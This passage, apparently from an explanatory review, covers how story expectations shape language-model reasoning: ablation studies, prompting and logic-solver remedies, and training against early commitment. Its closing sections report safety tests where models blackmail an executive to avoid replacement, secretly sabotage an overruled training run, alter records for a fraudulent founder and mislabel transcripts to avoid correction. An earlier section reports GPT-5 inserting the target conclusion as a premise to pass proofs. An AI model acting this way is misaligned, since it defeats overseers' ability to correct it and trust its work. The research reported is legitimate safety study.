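Liu and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over each passage and calculated the rank correlation between this average and narrativity across all the passages. They kept features with a correlation of at least 0.5. This left 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of each model's total.

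*Ablation* means switching a component off to find out what it contributes. To ablate features, the researchers subtracted the selected z × d terms from the hidden state and left the rest unchanged. They compared the results with those from ablating the same number of randomly chosen features, because removing any features may make a model worse.

#### What ablation changed

Removing the selected features made all three models worse at predicting text, with larger effects on more story-like passages. The correlation between narrativity and the added prediction error was between 0.83 and 0.86. Random ablation produced almost none. Removing selected neurons had a similar but usually weaker effect, and removing attention heads had little effect.

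The features also affected what the two larger models wrote. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who hits a pothole. When the researchers ablated the features most closely tied to characters, it wrote general advice about bicycle repair instead. Ablating all the selected features lowered the character rating of generated texts by 1.53 points in Llama and 1.86 in Gemma, compared with 0.06 and 0.36 for random features.

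The next table shows how ablation changed accuracy on six existing tests, in percentage points relative to random ablation.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of an English story (XStoryCloze) | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about personal blog stories (CosmosQA) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Science questions, as a non-narrative control (OpenBookQA) | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Truth against common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.8 | +2.5 |
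| Dialogue faithful to supplied facts (FaithDial) | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Replies supported by a source (BEGIN) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The features seem to matter for stories but not for science questions. Gemma's gain on the control means only that random ablation hurt it more than ablating the features did. In Gemma, features found with English texts also mattered for stories in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama the effect was limited to English.

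The contrast with the control is partly due to how the tests work. The researchers compared the probabilities of whole sentences for story endings, but of single answer letters for the science questions. The blog questions also used letters, so they are the better comparison, and the losses there were much smaller.

Some of the selected features may also respond to style. One Gemma feature, automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Stories probably have shorter sentences than contracts and scientific abstracts, so a feature that responds to full stops would pass the selection test without representing anything about plot. Ablating the features on plain instructions written in short sentences would help show how much of the effect is due to style.

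#### Why the hallucination results are mixed

Some researchers describe hallucination, a model's production of false or unsupported claims, as a kind of storytelling that fills gaps in the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore had reason to expect that ablation, by weakening the storytelling, would make truthful answers more likely. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose after ablation, but Gemma became less faithful on FaithDial, and neither model changed significantly on BEGIN.

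Of the three tests, TruthfulQA measures whether a model favors true answers over popular misconceptions, while the other two measure whether it favors replies that stay within the facts supplied, so storytelling could contribute to one kind of error and not the others. All three compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they don't show whether a model would invent less when writing freely. Even the gain on TruthfulQA is modest evidence, because Gemma started at 25.0%, barely above the 22.6% expected from guessing, and the researchers didn't correct for making many comparisons.

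#### From processing stories to overriding premises

Choosing the right ending for a short story usually means choosing the expected one. Ablating the features made the models worse at this, so the features probably support some expectations about how stories continue. The same expectations could mislead a model when a premise rules out the usual ending, but Liu and colleagues didn't test such stories. Yamin and colleagues found models contradicting what a story states but didn't look inside the models, so neither study shows that narrative features cause a model to override a premise.

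Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could combine them by ablating the features tied to event sequences and then asking the model about the forward and reversed stories. If the model got worse at forward stories and better at reversed ones, the features would very likely carry the expectation that causes come first. If it got worse at both, the features would probably just help it follow a story. Researchers could run a similar test on the two versions of the Agatha puzzle, told as a murder and as a committee nomination, to see whether these features help the model rule out the victim as the killer.

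## What reduces the errors

Most remedies for template answers change what the model writes before it answers. A careful person solving the Agatha puzzle would get the premises straight, list the suspects, judge each one and check the verdict against the rules. Researchers have tried to help models with each of these steps. They have also used a logic program to do the judging and changed how they train models. Switching off a model's narrative features isn't practical because it also makes the model worse at following stories.

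Any of these remedies could cause overcorrection. A prompt that makes a model look for hidden requirements may help it answer the car-wash question correctly but also lead it to recommend driving 50 metres to get a gift card. A fair test therefore needs questions where the familiar answer is wrong and similar questions where it is right, and most studies have used only the first kind.

### Stating the goal first

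STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a formula job candidates use to structure interview answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre version of the car-wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
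| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The jump from 0 to 17 is far too large to be luck. Jo also credits the facts with 10 percentage points and the further background with 5, but those gains amount to only two answers and one answer, so they could be luck.

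Jo attributes the gain to the Task heading, where the model has to write what the person wants to achieve. The model wrote a goal about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct replies, and a goal about the person in the three wrong ones. A model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a goal about the car makes "drive" the natural continuation. The causation could also run the other way, if a model already likely to answer "drive" is more likely to mention the car.

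Having the facts written out helped much less, as the third row shows. GPT-4 likewise restated who lived in the mansion before dropping Agatha from the suspects, and the models that chose the lions had just repeated that the lions had gone three days without food. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to list the facts given in a puzzle, which brought only moderate gains.

STAR worked much less well in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model correctly recommended driving in 20 of 20 trials and then in 100 of 100. Jo also put STAR inside the prompt of more than 60 lines used by InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. There, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

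Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four STAR headings and ended by recommending driving. But the InterviewMate prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, which leaves little room for four headings. The length limit alone may not have caused any of the errors. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much STAR contributed to the perfect score.

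Both studies use a single question, and a model that always recommends driving would pass it. Jo didn't try STAR on the gift-card test, though it might well pass, because the stated goal would then be to fetch a card.

A prompt can apparently work around a routing failure, in which a model represents a requirement but doesn't carry it into its answer, without repairing it. These results therefore conflict with the claim that prompting can't repair such a failure only if the claim means that no prompt can improve the final answer. The routing study measured which answer two open models preferred immediately, whereas STAR has a different model write several sentences first. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, the requirement is part of the text, and the model no longer has to rely on the internal step that failed. The patching result for Qwen3-14B fits this account,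 since the helpful hidden state came from a prompt that spelled out the requirement. However, the InterviewMate results show that the workaround breaks easily.

### Listing every suspect

*Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) introduces PRISM, a procedure based on techniques that criminal investigators and intelligence analysts use to compare competing hypotheses. In tests on the murder mysteries in MuSR, PRISM beat the general-purpose prompting strategies with all ten models, large and small.

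The researchers then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. Structuring the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the improvement beyond what filtering the information achieved. As a hypothetical example, if filtering alone took a model to 65% accuracy and the full procedure took it to 75%, structuring would account for 8.9 of the 10 additional points.

MuSR suits such a procedure unusually well because a solver who fills in the headings "means", "motive" and "opportunity" for each suspect is following the rule that generated the answer. *MuSR* (2023), the preprint that introduced the benchmark, explains that the stories also contain suspicious facts with no bearing on the answer, such as a suspect's ties to a gang. The headings also help a solver set these facts aside, since gang membership doesn't belong under any of the three.

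One MuSR case in *ABACUS* (2026) shows an error that this kind of structure can prevent. Someone has poisoned Murray with bleach, and both suspects, Gloria and Chris, had access to it. Gloria wanted revenge because Murray had leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. The only other evidence against Chris, a coach, is a three-year-old report of a player accidentally swallowing cleaning fluid. The model Kimi stretched that report into a possible blackmail motive, which the story never mentions, and named Chris. ABACUS instead uses separate questions about each suspect's means, opportunity and motive. An answer of strong support gets 1 point, partial support gets half a point and absent support gets none. Averaging these points, weighted by the probability of each answer, gives the following scores.

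| Suspect | Means | Opportunity | Motive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.55 |
| Gloria | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 2.37 |

Gloria is the right answer, and about 82% of her lead comes from motive. Simply adding the points is risky because a suspect with a perfect alibi could still score 2 out of 3, even though the rule requires all three conditions.

In the Agatha puzzle, a list could also restore a suspect whom the genre template leaves out. A solver who first lists all three residents, then checks whether each one hates Agatha and is no richer than her, has to check Agatha too and will find that she meets both conditions. This is an inference from how the procedure works. The PRISM results don't test it, because MuSR names both suspects in the question, so no suspect is missing.

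A list alone may not be enough, since GPT-4 named all three residents in one reply and still eliminated Agatha with a bad argument. The model would probably also need an instruction to rule out a suspect only by citing the premise that excludes them.

MuSR consists of mysteries, so it can't show whether PRISM makes models overcomplicate ordinary questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study of similar reasoning structures in which accuracy rose by up to 60% on dilemmas and case analyses, but weaker models' accuracy fell by up to 70% on some well-structured tasks.

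### Checking the answer against the rules

Checking GPT-4's last answer against the premises of the Agatha puzzle would have immediately exposed the mistake, because the answer contradicted them by making the killer richer than the victim. Such a check can rule out a wrong suspect without identifying the killer. When GPT-4 withdrew its accusation of the butler, it declared the premises inconsistent instead of considering Agatha. Checking therefore works best once every suspect has been listed.

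It also matters how specific the check is. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations without instructions and in all 20 with only the adviser role, but the question nearly gives the answer away. Bard, asked more vaguely to find the logical mistake in its proof, made a new one. Jo also suggests that STAR makes wrong answers harder to correct because the model has already argued for them, but the evidence is only four wrong STAR answers, two of which the model corrected.

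Rechecking can help with questions that resemble familiar ones. For example, 6 + 3 in base 7 is 12 (one seven and two ones), but in nearly all of a model's training data the answer is 9. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models usually work through such problems without backtracking, and that making them start with words that lead to backtracking, such as "Okay", improved performance by up to 60%. It also found that models overthink questions that need less reasoning, so rechecking may be wasted or harmful on those.

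### Thinking mode

Thinking mode lets a model take all these steps but doesn't require any of them. No 2026 study appears to compare the same model with thinking on and off on both altered riddles and their originals. Fascendini and colleagues ran their tests with thinking off.

The nearest comparison is BrainBench, whose trick questions have no matched versions. Tang found that thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. The published totals suggest 300 answers per setting, so these gains would be ten and nine answers, about the size of the sampling error.

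Scores in individual categories changed more, in both directions. With thinking, Claude gained 20 points on questions that invite a stereotyped assumption and lost 20 on trick questions about the scope of words. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics. Tang suggests that reasoning sometimes leads models to abandon a correct first answer. That may be true, but these categories have only 15 answers each, so a 20-point change is a difference of three answers.

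Thinking may also change how models read ordinary words. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) presents evidence that it makes them read "some" and "or" literally. Listeners who hear that some of the guests left normally assume that others stayed, but in logic "some" is compatible with "all". The literal reading would be an overcorrection in conversation, but the Agatha puzzle needs a similarly literal reading of "every person", which has to include the person doing the hating. Thinking mode could therefore improve a model's performance on the puzzle even if the model still expected victims to be innocent just as strongly.

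*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple tasks about the characters in a piece of text. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks that it already did nearly perfectly. Qwen3.6-27B did slightly worse with thinking when the prompt included one worked example.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines a weakness in comparisons between models with thinking switched on and off. With thinking off, a model may still reason in its visible answer. One way to suppress this reasoning is to begin the reply with "The answer is" and have the model continue from there.

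### Translating the rules for a solver

A language model can translate the premises into formulas and leave a logic solver to derive what follows. The solver uses only the formulas, so familiar stories about butlers don't affect its deductions. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which this method worked better on multi-step logic problems than prompting a model directly.

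But a story expectation can still enter through the translation. Suppose the model adds a premise that seems too obvious to question:

> For all x and y: if x killed y, then x ≠ y.

The premises of the Agatha puzzle now contradict each other, and contradictory premises entail every statement. A prover can therefore prove that the butler killed Agatha, and it can also prove that Charles did. Checking the premises for consistency first would reveal the problem.

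The example is hypothetical, but GPT-5 has added premises in a similar way. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate into Lean, a language in which software can verify proofs. When the models translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found little sign of systematic cheating. When the models had to fix their translation first and prove from it afterwards, GPT-5 added premises at the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 105 of these additions:

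| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion it was supposed to prove | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no apparent basis | 13 |
| A premise that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other additions | 4 |

The 17 additions of common knowledge are closest to what a narrative prior would produce. But GPT-5 often added premises after failing to complete a proof without them, so the main cause seems to have been pressure to finish the proof.

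DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it mistranslated some. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judging model didn't flag the error. Separating translation from proof also lowered accuracy on the larger set of problems, from about 85% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 76% for DeepSeek-R1. Brunello and colleagues point out that wrong formulas can happen to give the right result, so a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a faithful translation.

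Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check a model's translations from English into logic without using a language model. A grammar program works out the possible meanings of each English sentence, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. They used three small models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. Between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference on three standard sets of logic problems. Only 23% matched on a set of deliberately long sentences, and 43% of the translations on that set were not well-formed formulas.

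The next table compares the results of accepting the first translation that runs and of accepting only translations that pass the check. Each cell gives the share of all questions that the system got right, then the share of answered questions that it got right.

| Problem set | First translation that runs | Checked translations only |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% / 85.2% | 25.5% / 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% / 88.4% | 70.2% / 100% |
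| PrOntoQA | 51.1% / 98.6% | 56.7% / 100% |

With checking, the system made no mistakes on the questions it answered, but it left many unanswered because a single uncertified premise prevents it from answering. Asking a model to judge the formulas was a poor substitute. On the long sentences, the best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of those the researchers had altered.

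FOL-Proof could not check the Agatha puzzle as worded, because its logic has no equals sign and "every person except the butler" needs one. It also accepts any meaning the grammar allows, including some that few speakers would intend. For example, it certified formulas meaning "no A is P" as translations of sentences of the form "some A is not P".

Solvers overcorrect on ordinary questions because they use only what the translation states. A solver can't derive that an owner should drive to the car wash unless someone adds the fact that the car must be there. It will also make the mistake that *RULEBREAKERS* tests for and place Anne in Stockholm but not in Sweden. Every question in the smaller set used by Kim and colleagues had a yes-or-no answer, but both models reported "uncertain" about 27% of the time when they were free to choose. Translation is best suited to puzzles whose rules are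 complete.

### Training against early commitment

If a model settles on the butler before it has reasoned, its reasoning can only defend him. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, detect such early commitment in these steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and have the model answer immediately at each one, several times over.
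3. They record how often these early answers agree with the final one.
4. They calculate the rank correlation between this agreement and the position of the cut. A correlation below 0.4 counts as premature confidence, because agreement didn't rise steadily as the reasoning went on.

o3-mini counted the flaws in reasoning from two models with 32 billion parameters. On everyday questions, prematurely confident reasoning had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the rest. On MuSR, the averages were closer, at 1.14 and 1.05. Early commitment is therefore a poor indicator of reasoning quality on the kind of task closest to the Agatha puzzle.

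The training method rewards confidence that builds gradually. It cuts each piece of reasoning at six points and measures the share of early answers that are correct, c₁ to c₆. From these it calculates a penalty, which it scales and subtracts from the usual training signal:

> penalty = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty is −0.7, which works as a bonus. If the model is right throughout, the terms cancel and the penalty is 0.

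The formula counts correct answers, whereas the detection method counted answers that matched the model's own conclusion. If a model settles on the butler immediately and never changes its answer, its share of correct answers is 0 at every point, so its penalty is also 0. The ordinary reward still marks the final answer wrong, but the new term favours reasoning that reaches the right answer late and doesn't specifically penalise early commitment to a template answer.

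The gains were largest on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On the hard version, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.1%, compared with 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the share of responses with reasoning flaws fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions. On a competition test of 30 maths problems, a small model solved 13 at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11.

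Accuracy on the easy version of Countdown also rose slightly, from 79.2% to 81.4%. The training therefore doesn't seem to have made the model worse at problems that need little reasoning, which is some reassurance about overcorrection. But a model can't read a trick into a sum, and Gai and colleagues didn't test altered riddles. On those riddles, a model with more practice at revising its answer might rightly drop the familiar solution, or it might wrongly replace a plain reading with a trick.

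## Whether story-like test scenarios change what models do

Familiar stories might also affect what a model does when it acts on someone's behalf. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models facing replacement often blackmailed a fictional executive. Critics replied that the scenario read like a thriller and that the models were just continuing the plot.

These tests measure which actions a model chooses, not what it deduces from premises. The premises of the Agatha puzzle entail one answer, but nothing in the blackmail scenario entails that an AI will or won't send a threatening email. A model that sends one has done something its developers trained it not to do, but it hasn't made a logical mistake.

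### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* covers 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handles email for an invented company, Summit Bridge. The emails show that the company will replace Alex later that day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The models received no instruction to blackmail him.

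In one version, the model also had the goal of serving American interests, while the company was adopting a more global outlook. In another, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities. A control version removed both the threat and the conflict over goals. The table shows how often six of the models chose blackmail. Each figure in the first two columns is based on 100 replies.

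| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4's rate in the first version fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers added explicit prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. In the remaining cases, the model disobeyed a stated rule rather than drawing a faulty inference.

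### Chekhov's gun and nostalgebraist's criticism

Anthropic itself raised the objection that the prompts put many important details side by side, which may have made blackmail stand out as an option. It compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a story must use any detail it shows. Kyle's affair has nothing to do with the company's plans, so a reader will suspect it is in the emails for a reason.

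The control shows that the affair alone didn't lead to blackmail. But removing the threat takes away both the model's motive and the conflict that makes the emails resemble a thriller, so the control can't separate their effects. GPT-4.1's results are a little more informative. When replacement was the only threat, the scenario still contained the affair and the deadline, but GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in about 0% of replies, so those two plot elements were not enough to make that model blackmail him.

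The blogger nostalgebraist went much further than Anthropic, calling the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the debate that followed.

Critics of the tests argue that language models continue text plausibly, and that a prompt full of cues indicates what kind of text to continue. Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompt to make harmful behaviour more likely. In the prompt, the chief executive is unreachable, colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and his likely successors share his views, so a practised reader can guess what comes next. A model that writes the blackmail email shows that it understands the plot, which is poor evidence of what it would do in an ordinary office. The researchers also didn't identify a real situation that would give a model similar text and lead to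 similar harm. And because Claude will play almost any character that a prompt suggests, playing one in a test is little evidence of a lasting desire to survive.

A later remark gives the critics some support. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers who want a vivid result have a reason to choose a dramatic scenario.

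Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepted much of this explanation. He attributed the behaviour to the model's underlying tendency to predict what comes next, but argued that this doesn't excuse it. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid blackmail even in unrealistic situations, so even one scenario where its training fails is worth knowing about. Mowshowitz added that a model that recognises an artificial test and misbehaves anyway is more worrying than one that misbehaves in a realistic setting.

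Mowshowitz also found it significant that prompts tuned on Claude worked unchanged on other companies' models. This makes a quirk of Claude an unlikely explanation. The pull of a familiar plot could still explain the results, because the other models presumably learned from many of the same thrillers.

### When Claude said the situation was real

In a further test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 replies, Claude stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8%, stated that the situation was real in 21.4%, and took no position in 13.8%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the replies where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in an evaluation.

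Claude resorted to blackmail much less often when it recognised the scenario as artificial. If it had done so because it took the scenario for fiction, the rate should have been higher in those cases, so that explanation, at least in its simple form, is probably wrong.

A familiar plot could still have influenced the model. Characters in a thriller believe their danger is real, so a model continuing a thriller might write that the situation is real and then write the threat. A model that identifies a scenario as a possible evaluation may behave well because it predicts that its response will be graded, rather than because it treats the scenario as fiction. Claude sorted its own replies by whether they called the situation real or an evaluation. Whatever led it to call the situation real could also have led to the blackmail. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the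 process behind its answer.

Merely raising the question seems to have changed Claude's behaviour. Without the notice, Opus 4 chose blackmail in 86% or 96% of replies, depending on the version. With the notice, the published percentages imply about 80 cases of blackmail among the replies that took a position. Even if every undecided reply had contained blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%. The notice didn't change the threat or the affair, but it included an instruction to deliberate about the situation first, which may itself have lowered the rate.

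### Changing the wording

In reply to Hubinger, nostalgebraist presented versions of the scenario meant to be more realistic. The characters were more professional, the schedule was less rushed, and the replacement was an ordinary switch to another company's model. Blackmail fell to one case in 30 replies. But Claude Opus 4 still tried to undermine the switch in about half of the replies, and it often leaked news of the affair to other employees. Mowshowitz reports that nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result. Because the rewrite changed the facts and incentives along with the drama, we can't tell which change reduced the blackmail.

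One sentence in the instructions asked the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. When nostalgebraist removed that sentence from one of the rewritten versions, none of the ten replies showed concern with self-preservation. In the original scenario, however, removing it did not stop the blackmail. Aengus Lynch, one of Anthropic's researchers on the project, also reported that the behaviour persisted without it. The sentence could have a large effect in some versions, but it is an instruction to think about goals rather than a story cue.

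Louis Thomson tested other instructions more systematically with Prism, a system in which AI agents design and run experiments on an evaluation. Prism left the emails unchanged but removed lines that encouraged the model to work independently and not wait for confirmation. GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in all 25 replies checked with those lines and in all 25 without them. Removing the lines reduced the number of replies with direct threats from 20 to 14, but this difference could be due to chance.

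Thomson concludes from the wider investigation that small changes in wording push GPT-4.1 towards indirect blackmail, such as asking an ally to apply pressure. The evaluation's built-in scoring misses these cases. An experiment that removed story cues could therefore appear to reduce blackmail when it had only made it less direct.

None of these experiments changes only the storytelling. An experiment that did could present the same few hundred emails in two orders, with news of the affair either next to the replacement notice or far from it, among other people's secrets. The available actions would stay the same, and a question at the end could check whether the model had noticed the affair. If it had, and blackmail was still less common when the two emails were far apart, the order would be responsible. Even then, the model might have found the connection easier to see when the emails were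 close together, without treating them as a story. Prism also prepared neutral replacement sentences of the same length, which could serve as a placebo here to check whether just changing the wording has an effect.

### Newer models

According to Anthropic's account in The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail in this evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 also never used the affair as leverage in Thomson's experiment.

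Anthropic now blames the original behaviour mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). This explanation involves an expectation, learned from stories, about how an AI behaves when someone tries to shut it down. It differs from Chekhov's gun, which involves a habit of using every detail in a plot.

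The training results in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* give this view some support. Training on prompts very similar to the evaluation reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment. Training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, brought broader improvements. Stories can apparently change how a model acts, but they could improve its behavior even if stories didn't cause the original problem. The characters in the new stories also explain why they reject blackmail, as The Next Web notes, so the explanations may matter more than the plots.

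Newer models can score zero on the old test and still behave badly in other simulated crises. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures and then ran the scenarios 20 times per model. In one, an AI agent objects on ethical grounds to a training run at an AI company, and the project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run 19 times and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. But many of those ten intervened openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2.

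Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail nearly 50 percentage points less often when it called the situation an evaluation. Gemini's runs show no such gap, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

In another scenario, a company founder has the model help him hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in a way that could protect him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop, although he had told it to stop. The accomplice and the whistleblower are both familiar characters, so story patterns would explain these results only if they let us predict in advance which role the model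 would take, as with the suspects in detective stories. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking models, because the researchers were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenarios against particular models.

The follow-up's most controlled experiment changed the incentive but kept the story the same. Models read transcripts in which an AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, then labelled whether it had followed the instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant". In one condition, the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead stated that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" this way, the error rate was 3.3%. Claude Mythos Preview's error rates in these two conditions were 85.6% and 16.7%, and its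 error rate was 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence.

The transcripts were the same throughout, so their plots can't explain the differences. Unlike the blackmail scenario, this task also has a correct answer, and the model sometimes acknowledged it in its reasoning before giving the other label. Lynch and colleagues infer that the models were trying to protect behaviour they considered right. A model can therefore understand the stated facts and still contradict them because of what it expects its answer to cause. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it returned no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it refused to choose one.
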